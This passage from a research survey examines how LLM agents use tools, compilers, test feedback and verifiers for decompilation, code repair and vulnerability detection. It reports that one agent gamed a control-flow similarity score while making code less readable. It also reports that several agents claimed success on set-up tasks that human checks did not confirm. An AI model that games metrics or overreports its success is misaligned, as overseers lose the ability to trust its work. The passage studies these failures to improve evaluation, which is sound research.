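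For Qwen3-32B, the format lowered the score by 12.8 points, and the calls with placeholder results lowered it by another 27.6. A working calculator raised the score by 24.8 points, leaving a net loss of 15.6. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the tool-calling procedure the tool-use tax. The calculator could not make up for this loss because the model rarely needed it. Reasoning without tools, the model could already solve 94% of the problems on which the calculator helped.

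The prompts probably inflate the tax. They tell the agent to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to do any itself. When the calculator returns only a placeholder, a model that follows this instruction cannot get the answer, so the low scores in that row partly measure the effect of relying on a broken tool. The prompts also require the model without tools to write out its working before the answer, whereas the agent's final response gives the answer first and then a brief explanation.

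On the questions about short texts, the tax was much smaller. Qwen3-32B scored 84.2% without tools and 83.0% with them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a calculator that always returned the correct final answer, whatever the model entered. GPT-4.1-mini still got 17.8% of the arithmetic problems wrong. In those cases, it either didn't call the calculator or received the correct answer and reported a different one.

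### Right answers with weaker reasoning

Tools can also raise a model's accuracy while making its written reasoning worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied this effect in competition mathematics, again not in code analysis. They selected problems for which running Python code helps but cannot replace a mathematical argument. Seven models attempted 1,000 of these problems with and without a Python interpreter.

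Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter. GPT-5 compared the reasoning in pairs of solutions by the same model and chose the one with fewer errors. It chose the solution written without tools in 52.4% of comparisons on average. Solutions written with tools also left out slightly more of the steps in a reference solution. With tools, models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical errors and unsupported assumptions. For example, they tested many cases by computer and treated the pattern they found as proven.

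In the study, tools made some models more accurate without weakening their reasoning, as judged by GPT-5. The largest accuracy gain was 19.3 points, for o4-mini, whose reasoning GPT-5 rated about equally good with and without tools. Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5 points, and GPT-5 preferred that model's reasoning with tools in 58.6% of comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini's solutions without tools won 41.5% more often, but its accuracy also fell slightly with tools.

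The gap was wider for solutions with more tool calls. Heavy tool use may have caused this, but models may also call tools more often on problems where they reason badly anyway. When one added sentence told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints, GPT-5 preferred the new solutions to the old ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

An agent analyzing code could take a similar shortcut. It could run `processOrder` with ten short item names, see no crash and report that the function is safe. The test results would be correct, but a 64-character item name would still overflow the buffer.

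## Repairing decompiled code with compiler and test feedback

A failed test reveals an error in the code, although passing a few tests doesn't prove that the code is correct. Researchers have used errors found this way as iterative feedback in decompilation, where the goal is C code that compiles and behaves like the original binary.

### From decompiler output to working C

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, describe a loop with five steps:

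1. A decompiler turns the binary into C-like pseudo-code.
2. The model rewrites the pseudo-code as C.
3. A compiler builds the result. If it fails, the harness returns the compiler's messages.
4. The harness runs the program on test inputs. If an output is wrong, it returns the input with the actual and expected outputs.
5. The model revises its code, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the model runs out of turns.

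In one example, the original function returns a list that starts at its input and rises by 2 at each step, so the input 3 gives 3, 5, 7. The model's first version computed the later elements as `(i + 1) * 2 + size`. It compiled but returned 3, 7, 9. After receiving the failed test, the model corrected the expression to `i * 2 + a1`.

The study reports how often the code compiles and how often it also passes the tests. Neither measure covers inputs outside the tests.

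### Training on errors

AutoDecompiler is a family of open-weight models trained for this loop. The researchers first fine-tuned existing code models on pairs of low-level code and original source code. They then trained the models on 10,000 functions, with up to three attempts at each, using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The main part of the reward for an attempt is −1 if the code does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes or times out, −0.3 if an output is wrong, and 1 if all tests pass. Smaller parts of the reward are for valid C and similarity to the original source.

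The reward for a whole series of attempts is

$$R = R_{\text{final}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{first}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{hist}} - 0.20\,R_{\text{reg}}$$

$R_{\text{final}}$ and $R_{\text{first}}$ are the rewards for the last and first attempts, and $R_{\text{hist}}$ is the average reward for all attempts before the last. $R_{\text{reg}}$ measures how far later attempts fall below the best earlier one, so a revision that breaks working code receives an extra penalty.

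The tests use C versions of two public sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (974 tasks), each compiled at four optimisation levels, from `-O0` to `-O3`. The table shows averages over the four levels for systems that start from IDA's pseudo-code.

| System | HumanEval, compiles | HumanEval, passes | MBPP, compiles | MBPP, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA Pro alone | 25.00% | 20.73% | 11.20% | 9.03% |
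| DeepSeek-V4, one answer | 78.51% | 71.95% | 79.55% | 60.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4 in DeepSeek Harness | 95.58% | 93.75% | 71.71% | 60.87% |
| DeepSeek-V4 in DecLLM | 94.97% | 83.54% | 86.97% | 67.40% |
| AutoDecompiler, 6.7 billion parameters | 95.28% | 94.13% | 88.17% | 64.77% |

Across both sets, 18.10% of IDA Pro's outputs compiled and 14.88% passed the tests, compared with 91.73% and 79.45% for AutoDecompiler. Most of this gap comes from compilation. Of the outputs that compiled, 82% of IDA's and 87% of AutoDecompiler's passed. IDA's output is meant for human readers and uses placeholder types such as `_DWORD`, which a C compiler rejects unless they are defined. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) found that IDA's raw output passed the tests for 86% of HumanEval functions and 87% of MBPP functions. A build set-up that defines the placeholders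 could explain much of the difference between the two studies.

AutoDecompiler's reported scores also seem to leave out about a third of the cases. Its HumanEval pass rate at `-O1` is 93.52%, which is not a possible share of the benchmark's 164 functions (153 would be 93.29% and 154 would be 93.90%). The pass and compilation rates at that level both fit 108 functions, of which 103 compiled and 101 passed. The rates at the other levels fit 131, 101 and 100 functions, while those for IDA Pro and DeepSeek-V4 fit all 164. If every omitted case were a failure, AutoDecompiler's score of 94.13% would fall to about 63%.

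The effect of reinforcement learning is uncertain for the same reason. With three turns, the fine-tuned model's pass rate on HumanEval was 72.78% before this training and 94.13% after it, but its rate on MBPP rose only from 62.23% to 64.77%. The model's HumanEval score at `-O1` before the training was 71.03%, which no whole number of passes out of 108 functions can give either, so the before and after scores probably cover different functions.

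Liu, Raff and Micinski independently tested the AutoDecompiler version that reads assembly code, and it passed the tests for 1% of HumanEval functions. This is far below the 79.32% that the original paper reports for the 6.7-billion-parameter model of that kind. A gap this large suggests that the set-ups differed, perhaps in the prompt, the model release or the use of feedback.

### A general harness on two test sets

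DeepSeek-V4 received no training for this loop. DeepSeek Harness, a general coding harness, let it edit files, run commands and revise its code. On HumanEval, its pass rate rose from 71.95% to 93.75%. On MBPP, the rate barely moved, going from 60.73% to 60.87%. The MBPP average hides a gain on unoptimised code and a loss on heavily optimised code:

| DeepSeek-V4 on MBPP | `-O0` | `-O1` | `-O2` | `-O3` |
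|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, one answer | 59.22% | 61.45% | 63.44% | 58.79% |
| Passes, with harness | 69.21% | 63.39% | 56.65% | 54.21% |
| Compiles, one answer | 74.25% | 79.15% | 84.59% | 80.22% |
| Compiles, with harness | 82.39% | 73.45% | 67.07% | 63.92% |

At `-O1` and above, less code compiled with the harness than without it. But across all levels, 85% of the code that compiled passed with the harness, compared with 76% without it. Revision may therefore have corrected the code's behaviour while more runs ended without a usable program. An agent with a compiler should notice a failed build, so some runs may have hit a limit or returned code that did not fit the test program. The published scores do not separate these causes.

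Codex, running GPT-5.6 Luna on assembly code, had a similar problem. Its pass rate rose from 60.06% to 66.34% on HumanEval and fell from 55.78% to 51.86% on MBPP. On MBPP at `-O3`, the share of its code that compiled dropped from 85.90% to 54.43%.

DecLLM, a fixed repair loop that returns compiler and runtime errors to the model, raised DeepSeek-V4's pass rate on MBPP by 6.7 percentage points. It did worse than the general harness on HumanEval, so neither design was better on both benchmarks.

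Familiarity with the tasks may also affect the results. Both sets are public, and Liu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying models may have seen them in training. With more turns, a model might recognise a well-known HumanEval task and write the solution from memory. The main text also doesn't describe using separate tests for feedback and scoring. If the same tests were used for both, the pass rate measures how often a model could satisfy tests it had already seen.

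### Inputs that the tests leave out

Liu, Raff and Micinski checked how much such tests miss. They used a fuzzer to generate inputs for each original function, then compared its behaviour with the decompiled version's. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently on at least one new input.

One of these functions, `decode6`, converts a position in a sequence into image coordinates. It divides the image into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. None of the ten supplied tests reaches the narrower band. The decompilation model SK2Decompile used one variable for both the fixed width of six and the width of the current band. Its code passed all ten tests but returned (8, −2) instead of (12, 6) for position 100 in an image 16 wide and 8 high.

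Rewriting decompiled code with a language model can make it compile more often but match the original's behavior less often. On 291 functions from real libraries, 75% of Ghidra's outputs compiled and 74% matched the original on every generated input. After the model LLM4Decompile rewrote Ghidra's output, 90% compiled but only 62% matched. The model replaced visible placeholders with plausible types, fields and constants, some of which were wrong.

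A harness can search for such differences and return them as feedback. *Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) presents SymDec, a system that uses symbolic execution. This technique treats a program's inputs as unknowns and records the conditions that lead down each path. A solver then looks for an input on which the original and the new program give different outputs, and SymDec runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference.

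In one example, a function must reject any request that extends past the end of a buffer. The decompiled version adds the request's offset and length as 32-bit numbers. If the offset is 4,294,967,295 and the length is 1, the sum wraps around to 0 and the function accepts the request. The supplied tests include boundary cases but not this one.

SymDec found confirmed differences in 4.5% of the programs that passed all ten of their tests, while fuzzing found them in 2.4%. Hu and colleagues also gave a model one chance to repair programs that compiled but failed a test. With the test results alone, 90.1% of the repaired programs passed all ten tests, compared with 90.7% with added fuzzing results and 93.3% with added symbolic results. The same tests had supplied the feedback, so passing them does not establish that the repairs were faithful.

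Only 56.5% of the 960 decompilation tasks ended with a program that passed its tests and showed no difference in a completed comparison. Many other comparisons timed out or remained incomplete.

Both methods need a reference to compare against. *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* (2026) notes that an analyst with an unknown binary may have no test suite, so it uses the original binary as the reference.

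### A similarity score that agents exploited

Feedback can also steer an agent towards the wrong goal. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, Archibald and Thijssen (2026) wanted agents to make decompiled code easier to read. They first gave an agent Ghidra's tools but no measure of progress. In binaries with hundreds of functions, it properly analysed only 10% to 15% of the functions.

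They then added a tool that recompiled the agent's code and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely its control-flow graph (the map of possible paths through a function) matched that of the original binary. The agent revised the functions with low scores, and the harness kept a new version only if the overall score rose. Within a few iterations, scores rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95.

But the code became harder to read. The agent kept names such as `var_48`, left types unspecified and copied low-level details that a compiler normally adds. Staying close to the decompiler's output was the easiest way to preserve the graph, and clear names did not raise the score. A good score also did not guarantee correct behaviour. For example, changing `>= 3` to `>= 4` in `may_open` would leave the graph unchanged but lock out users at level 3.

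The replacement, the Quantitative Readability Score, combines similarity with three measures of readability:

$$\text{QRS} = B \times (0.34\,L + 0.33\,S + 0.33\,I)$$

$L$ is higher when a small language model finds the code more predictable. $S$ falls with more branches, deeper nesting and longer functions, and $I$ falls with more `goto` statements, unexplained numbers and other style violations per line. $B$ is 1 if the similarity is at least 0.85 and 0.1 otherwise. A function with $L = 0.82$, $S = 0.68$ and $I = 0.71$ scores 0.74 if it meets the similarity threshold and 0.07 if it does not.

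Archibald and Thijssen tested whether compiler feedback helps an agent repair decompiled code, using 210 simple binaries. When the agent received scores but could not run commands, 53 binaries stayed below the target of 0.75. When it could also run a compiler and read the errors, 18 binaries missed the targets. Total iterations fell from 1,453 to 826, although each iteration took longer.

These results show that the agent could raise the new score, but not that people found the code easier to read, because the researchers used the same score to guide the agent and to evaluate its work. They acknowledge this circularity and did not ask human readers to judge the code.

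### Success as agents and people judge it

An agent may also have to decide for itself whether it has finished. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) asked agents to install an analysis tool, build a software project and run the tool on it. The benchmark has 35 combinations of seven tools and ten projects. A person re-ran each finished set-up and compared its output with a reference.

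The first figure in each table cell is the share of tasks the agent reported as successful, averaged over three runs. The second is the share a person verified in one of those runs.

| Architecture | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 73% / 9% | 98% / 6% | 49% / 3% | 93% / 23% | 78% / 10% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100% / 9% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 57% | 87% / 63% | 97% / 37% |
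| ExecutionAgent | 30% / 40% | 63% / 54% | 50% / 57% | 86% / 77% | 57% / 57% |
| AnalysisAgent | 77% / 54% | 97% / 75% | 94% / 91% | 97% / 94% | 91% / 79% |

RAG-Agent searches the web and writes complete set-up scripts, while Mini-SWE-Agent works one command at a time. Both often stopped too early, for instance after the tool had printed its help message or analysed a toy file. ExecutionAgent, which is designed to build projects and run their tests, has equal averages, but its individual reports may still have been unreliable. Agents can also miss their own successes. In one Mini-SWE-Agent run, the analysis produced three correct warnings, but an outdated status message led the agent to conclude it had failed.

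Bouzenia and colleagues built AnalysisAgent to address these problems. It works in fixed stages, shortens long logs with fixed rules, and sends its evidence to a judge, a separate model call that can reject a claim of success. In a single test run with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing the judge lowered verified success from 89% to 69%. Removing the log shortening lowered it further, to 51%, because error messages got lost among hundreds of other lines. Even with the judge, the agent's reports were not fully reliable. With GPT-5-nano, the agent reported success on 77% of tasks, and the human check confirmed 54%.

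### More cautious repairs with a verifier

Using a checker does not always raise an agent's final score, even when the checker applies the same rules as the score. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) gave agents 231 faulty networks to repair. The agents edited the text files that tell routers where to send traffic. A verifier simulated the network and reported which requirements the edits had fixed, left broken or newly broken.

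The fix score is the number of repaired requirements divided by the total number of requirements that were repaired, still broken or newly broken. The regression rate is the number of newly broken requirements divided by the same total. Each agent could take up to 30 steps, with or without access to the verifier during the repair.

| Model | Fix score, no verifier | Fix score, verifier | Regressions, no verifier | Regressions, verifier |
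|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.6% | 20.0% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2% | 40.8% | 4.4% | 1.3% |

The verifier helped the small Qwen model on both measures. With it, GPT-5 mini broke less code but also repaired less, and Asadli and colleagues suggest that the checks made the model more cautious. Chance may account for part of the drop. With the verifier, its fix score was 42.7% with a 20-step limit and 40.8% with a 30-step limit, a difference the researchers think may be partly due to random variation.

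In a second comparison, both models had the verifier, but the harness either put the network files in the prompt or let the model fetch them. GPT-5 mini scored 49.1% with the files in the prompt and 40.8% when it fetched them, while Qwen scored higher when it fetched them (20.0% versus 14.8%). *Humans vs. Machines* found the opposite pattern, with weaker models gaining most from having everything in the prompt. The programs in that study were small, whereas these networks average about 16,000 lines of configuration.

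### Tools that models did not call

Feedback and tools cannot help a model that never requests them. In *ReF Decompile*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) offered two general-purpose models a tool for reading values stored outside a function's instructions. For example, if the source code contains the number 3.14, the assembly may show only the address where the program stores it. A model that doesn't look up the value has to guess it.

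Both models answered without calling the tool, and offering it lowered GPT-4o's pass rate on HumanEval from 21.34% to 19.05%. When the researchers wrote the tool calls and results into the conversation themselves, the rate rose to 23.17%. When they replaced jump addresses in the assembly code with readable labels, GPT-4o's pass rate was 27.74% without the tool, 26.22% when offered it and 32.01% when given its results.

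The values could therefore help GPT-4o, but it did not request them. Both models date from 2024, so this result may not hold for newer models such as those in *ICALL-BENCH*. Feng and colleagues also trained a smaller model on examples of tool calls. It learned to request the values and had a pass rate of 60.37%, compared with 53.35% for a version trained without the tool.

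## Finding security flaws and rejecting false alarms

Unlike an agent that repairs code, which can learn from a failed test, an agent that searches for security flaws usually has to decide for itself whether it has found one. Extra tools can help it find more real flaws but can also add false positives.

### Specialised tools on Windows components

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on 20 Windows components. Microsoft doesn't publish their source code, so the agents worked from binaries. Ordinary programs can call functions in these components, and Windows may run several calls at once. If the component doesn't coordinate the calls, one can free a block of memory that another is still using. To find such a flaw, an analyst has to notice that two calls use the same memory and check that no lock prevents them from using it at the same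 time. Of the 379 functions that other programs can call, 64 have a known flaw of this kind.

The baseline agents, Codex and Claude Code, could already decompile and disassemble functions and look them up by name or address in their default set-up. The specialised tools also list every reference to an address and each function's callers and callees, and retrieve Windows' own records about a component. The researchers gave the same tools to their own harness, SLYP, and also ran it without them.

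| Model | Agent | Found, of 64 | False positives | Tokens per component | Minutes per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, default | 61 | 5 | 1.1 million | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, specialised tools | 64 | 7 | 1.3 million | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | SLYP, without them | 62 | 6 | 0.8 million | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | SLYP, specialised tools | 64 | 2 | 3.0 million | 34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, default | 49 | 17 | 3.8 million | 12.6 |
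| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, specialised tools | 62 | 4 | 5.0 million | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SLYP, without them | 59 | 10 | 1.7 million | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SLYP, specialised tools | 64 | 4 | 3.4 million | 13.8 |

With the tools, Claude Code found more flawed functions and reported fewer harmless ones, raising its precision from 74% to 94%. Codex found three more flawed functions but also reported two more harmless ones, so its precision fell from 92% to 90%. The harness also mattered. Without the specialised tools, Opus 4.6 found ten more flawed functions when run in SLYP than in Claude Code, but with them it found only two more.

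These are best-case figures. Repeated scans of one component can return different results, so Lee and colleagues ran each agent three times and counted only its strongest run on each component. A single scan would probably do worse. Codex's small changes may be due to chance.

The answer key also favours the agents. It consists of flaws that SLYP, Codex or Claude Code found and people confirmed, plus some that other researchers had reported independently. A flaw that everyone missed isn't on the list, so a score of 64 out of 64 doesn't rule out other flaws.

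The agents still did far better than a conventional analyser. Lee and colleagues rebuilt and improved COMRace, a published tool for this kind of flaw. Its most thorough setting found 35 of the 64 functions with 216 false positives, and the setting with the fewest false positives found 30 with 147. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they ran in SLYP, found 42 with 7 false positives. COMRace flags every function that accesses shared memory under inconsistent locking, even if the access is harmless. The comparison is somewhat biased against COMRace, because a real flaw that only COMRace found would probably count as a false positive.

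The agents also tried to confirm 40 cases by producing a crash that a debugger could trace to the reported code. In their default set-up, Codex and Claude Code confirmed none, but they couldn't run anything on the test machine, so this result is little evidence of how well they reason. With a tool that ran their test programs and returned the outcome, each confirmed 13. With all the tools, Codex confirmed 22 and Claude Code 26. Strong and weak models differed more in confirmation than in detection. With the full tool set in SLYP, Haiku 4.5 confirmed 5 cases and Opus 4.6 confirmed 27.

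### The same source code with and without a tool loop

*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared agents to plain models that received the same source code. Its benchmark contains 1,000 known flaws in C and C++ projects, each with the code from before and after the fix. Paired accuracy is the share of flaws that a system reports in the old version but not in the fixed one, so a system that always reports a flaw would score zero.

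The plain model's prompt contained only the code relevant to the flaw, typically about 2,200 tokens. Another language model had selected this code with Joern, starting from the known fix, so a good search had already been done for the plain model. The agent worked in a copy of the project in which placeholders hid everything else. On 300 of the flaws, the tool loop raised the F1 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 11.7 percentage points and its paired accuracy by 15.0. For GPT-5.5, both measures fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

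DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in a mode that answers without first reasoning at length. The tool loop gives the model several turns to reason, which may explain part of its gain. Sun and colleagues also tested its reasoning mode, but only outside an agent, so they can't separate the effects of the tools and the extra reasoning.

Agents rarely missed flaws because they failed to find the relevant code. Agents given the whole project did nearly as well as those given only the relevant parts. In a sample of 100 flaws, the agents had read 95.6% of the key statements for the flaws they detected and 87.2% for the flaws they missed. In the failed runs in *Reveree*, agents also reached the right code but did not understand it.

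The prompt still has to include the relevant code. In one flaw, a function in an email program gets memory from another function and uses the result without checking it. The second function returns a null pointer when the requested size is zero. The fix changed only the first function, so a prompt with just the changed code would leave out the reason for the crash. For 60% of the flaws in the benchmark, the relevant code extends beyond what the fix changed. Adding the missing code to the prompt raised the plain models' F1 on such flaws by 7.5 to 13.0 points.

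Scores also depend on what counts as a detection. The same function contains another possible null pointer, and a lenient benchmark would give credit for reporting it. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge whether each report described the intended flaw. Its verdicts agreed with people's on 66% to 78% of reports, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 35% to 58% if every report were accepted. GPT-5.5 still disagreed with people often enough that a one-point difference between a model and its agent is meaningless.

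### Scanning whole projects

Outside a benchmark, nobody has narrowed the search for flaws in advance. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven systems that scan entire projects. Two were the general agents Codex and Claude Code, which searched the code with ordinary commands and had no internet access. Five were specialised systems, in which a language model does fixed jobs within a larger analysis. KNighter, for instance, uses a model to write new rules for the Clang Static Analyzer, and IRIS uses one to label the functions that a CodeQL query should track. The other four were conventional static analysers. The comparison did not include a model prompted alone.

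The systems first looked for 265 known flaws, each searching for the types it supports. They then scanned 24 current projects or parts of projects, such as Linux's sound code, with an unknown number of flaws. For these scans, the table gives the share of examined warnings that were false. Codex and the specialised systems in the table used GPT-5.4, and Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| System | Known flaws found, C/C++ | Known flaws found, Java | False warnings, C/C++ | False warnings, Java | Average cost per project | Average time per project |
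|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 9% | 32% | $5.38 | 15 min |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 74% | 82% | $9.67 | 13 min |
| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 | – | 95% | – | $85.15 | 197 min |
| KNighter | 0 of 110 | – | 96% | – | $2.36 | 105 min |
| IRIS | – | 33 of 105 | – | 79% | $2.02 | 36 min |
| LLMDFA | – | 1 of 39 | – | 100% | $58.29 | 1,504 min |
| InferROI | – | 33 of 50 | – | 96% | $12.99 | 44 min |
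| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 86% | 77% | – | 21 min |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | – | 86% | – | – | 61 min |
| SpotBugs | – | 23 of 155 | – | 86% | – | 3 min |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 | 100% | 93% | – | 1 min |

The general agents found by far the most known flaws. With the same model, Codex found 66 and RepoAudit found 2. RepoAudit follows paths from a predefined list of starting points and asks the model to describe them in a set format, but later steps sometimes can't read the descriptions. A better model didn't help such systems much. IRIS found 43 flaws with the much older GPT-4 and 33 with GPT-5.4, although the newer model gave fewer false alarms.

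Much of what the systems lacked was knowledge of each project's own functions. In one missed memory leak, a function allocates a message with `nlmsg_new` and returns early without freeing it. Codex and Claude Code searched the file of more than 17,000 lines for calls that allocate memory but did not recognise `nlmsg_new` as one. Li and colleagues then gave four systems a correct list of each project's functions for allocating and freeing memory and repeated the test on 50 memory leaks. With the list, Codex found 45 leaks, up from 34, and Claude Code found 48, up from 40. CodeQL rose from 3 to 28 and RepoAudit from 0 to 24. The list helped these two more rigid systems most, but they still found fewer leaks than the agents had found without it.

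On the current projects, Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 9 were false, while Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were false. Codex therefore reported slightly more real flaws (35 against 28) and left far fewer warnings to check. Li and colleagues suggest that Codex checked its suspicions more thoroughly, since it made 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code made 21. That ratio is weak evidence, because Claude Code made nearly twice as many calls in total, and for a given number of calls, an agent that reports fewer warnings will have more calls per warning.

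Codex also had a conflict of interest, because it decided which warnings were false, including its own. People rechecked 621 of its verdicts and agreed with 94.4%. They sampled up to five warnings for each combination of tool, project and verdict, which covered all 44 of Codex's own warnings. But the agreement rate combines all tools, so it doesn't show whether Codex judged its own warnings more leniently.

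Cost and running time vary with how each system uses its model. RepoAudit's highest cost for a single project was $1,247.66, with the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. LLMDFA explores every path from each starting point and took about 25 hours per project on average. The two general agents took about 15 minutes.

### Why a correct path can still be a false alarm

Many analysers look for a data-flow path from a source, where outside data enters a program, to a sink, an operation that can do damage. The Joern query for `processOrder` found such a path from the parameter `item` to `strcpy`, which copies it into a buffer of 64 characters. Suppose that this is the only code that calls `processOrder`:

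```c
void handleRequest(char *text, int count) {
    if (strlen(text) < 64)
        processOrder(text, count);
}
```

The path from `text` to `strcpy` is correct, but `text` never has more than 63 characters, so it fits in the buffer with its terminating zero. A path to a sink is part of a flaw only if it can carry harmful data. If another function called `processOrder` without checking the length, the same path inside `processOrder` would be part of a real flaw.

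A warning can therefore be false for several reasons even if the path is right. An attacker may not control the source, a check may stop dangerous values, or the program may convert them into something harmless on the way. The conditions along the path may also be impossible to satisfy together. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a test program in which user input reaches a database query only if (7 × 18) + 106 is not greater than 200. The sum is 232, so the input never reaches the query.

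Other reported paths don't exist. One of the same test programs stores user input in a table under `keyB` and a fixed text under `keyA`. It then reads `keyA` and uses the result in a system command, so the command contains only the fixed text. A person sees this quickly, but CodeQL and Semgrep both warn that user input reaches the command, because they track what enters and leaves the table without separating the keys.

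Li and colleagues sorted 5,896 false warnings by main cause, mostly using Codex. People who checked 425 of Codex's labels agreed with 87.8% of them. In 63% of cases, the tool that raised the warning had misjudged a single point in the program, for instance by treating harmless code as a source or a sink. That share drops to 52% when excluding IRIS with GPT-4, which produced nearly a third of the false warnings.

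Missing context from other functions caused another 15%. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in Linux because a function returned early without freeing memory, but the function's caller frees that memory whenever the call fails. For CodeQL, missing context was the most common cause. Overlooking a check or clean-up step that made the code safe caused a further 9%.

Language models also made mistakes about which code can run together. The text editor Vim has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. A model assumed that the first of two consecutive calls ran the Haiku version and the second ran the Windows version, even though no build of Vim contains both.

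### Filtering warnings one at a time

Because conventional analysers give so many false warnings, several researchers use language models only to filter them. The model classifies each warning as real or false. It can mistakenly keep a false warning or dismiss a real one, and dismissing a real one hides a flaw that the analyser had already found.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that are now old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 433 warnings from an analyser at Tencent. Employees had judged 328 of the warnings false and 105 real. The study took the majority of three answers, and the table shows the range across the models.

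| Method | Accuracy | False warnings removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 40–55% | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Prompt with solved examples | 50–72% | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| LLM4SA | 86–92% | 84–96% | 65–86% |
| LLM4PFA | 93–94% | 94–98% | 75–88% |

Dismissing every warning would be 76% accurate on this set, and all the results in the first two rows are below that. LLM4SA puts hundreds of lines of related code into one prompt, including the functions that call the suspicious code and those it calls. LLM4PFA adds the conditions that static analysis extracts from each path and has an agent work out whether they can all be true at once. Most of the gain came with LLM4SA's single prompt, which raised each model's accuracy by 36 to 49 points over the basic prompt. LLM4PFA added another 2 to 7 points.

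LLM4PFA cost at most 12 cents per warning and took 13 to 58 seconds, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for an employee. But it dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Du and colleagues suggest that it could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of manual review.

Xiong and Zhang tested whether agents filter out false alarms better than prompting alone. The plain model received the warning, the complete flagged file and an outline of the project. The agents could also open other files, though one of the three harnesses, Aider, averaged a single round, so it hardly iterated. In a public set of small Java programs, 1,325 were harmless, but at least one of four analysers had flagged 1,303 of those. The table shows the percentage of harmless programs that still had a warning after filtering.

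| Model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent looks best, but when Xiong and Zhang ran it on the 1,411 programs with real flaws, it dismissed 314 of them, or 22%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of flaw: it was 1% for SQL injection, where user input alters a database query, but 77% for weak encryption and 85% for weak hashing. Weak encryption and hashing don't depend on a path that the agent can follow, and it often treated warnings about them only as advice. Xiong and Zhang ran this check only on their best agent, so it is unclear whether the plain prompt would have dismissed fewer.

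DeepSeek Chat got worse with every harness. In 145 cases, it was right when prompted alone and wrong in SWE-agent, and all 145 were harmless programs. The agent looked for anything suspicious instead of checking the given warning. In one case, the prompted model correctly dismissed a warning because the program had made the user's text safe to display. The agent read the same program and kept the warning, citing missing cookie settings and an unhandled error.

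Real projects give a less tidy picture. Xiong and Zhang took 50 CodeQL warnings from Java projects, 19 of them real, and most agents were a little more accurate than the plain prompt. With DeepSeek Chat, the plain prompt dismissed 11 of the 19 real warnings, and no agent dismissed more than 2. GPT-5 in OpenHands recognised 28 of 30 false warnings, the highest rate on these Java projects, but it also dismissed 12 of 18 real ones. (Two runs did not finish.)

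Their most informative experiment used 50 warnings from C and C++ projects. The projects existed before Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff, but the scanned versions date from after it. They varied what information the model was given and whether it could look for more.

| Set-up with Claude Sonnet 4 | False warnings recognised, of 22 | Correct warnings dismissed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 8 | 1 |
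| Plain prompt with the wording of LLM4SA | 17 | 9 |
| Plain prompt with related code chosen by fixed rules | 12 | 2 |
| Plain prompt with every file the full agent had read | 8 | 1 |
| SWE-agent, limited to one turn | 9 | 1 |
| SWE-agent, unable to open other files | 10 | 0 |
| SWE-agent, full version | 21 | 1 |

Pasting the files that the agent had read into the prompt did not help. At Tencent, by contrast, a fuller prompt brought most of the gain. The kind of warning may explain the difference. With only one turn, the agent lost 14 correct verdicts, 12 of them about variables that CodeQL had reported as unused. The full agent searched for each variable's name and found a later use, sometimes dozens of lines below. A text search finds such uses reliably, but a model reading several long files at once can miss them. Tencent's warnings were about null pointers, array limits and division by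 zero. The hard part of judging those is following conditions through code that a prompt can include.

An "unused variable" warning also has little to do with security, so 21 out of 22 shouldn't be read as the agent's success rate on serious flaws. Xiong and Zhang report that, on the Java programs, each verdict from this agent cost 15 cents and used about 131,000 tokens on average.

### Small local models against Bandit

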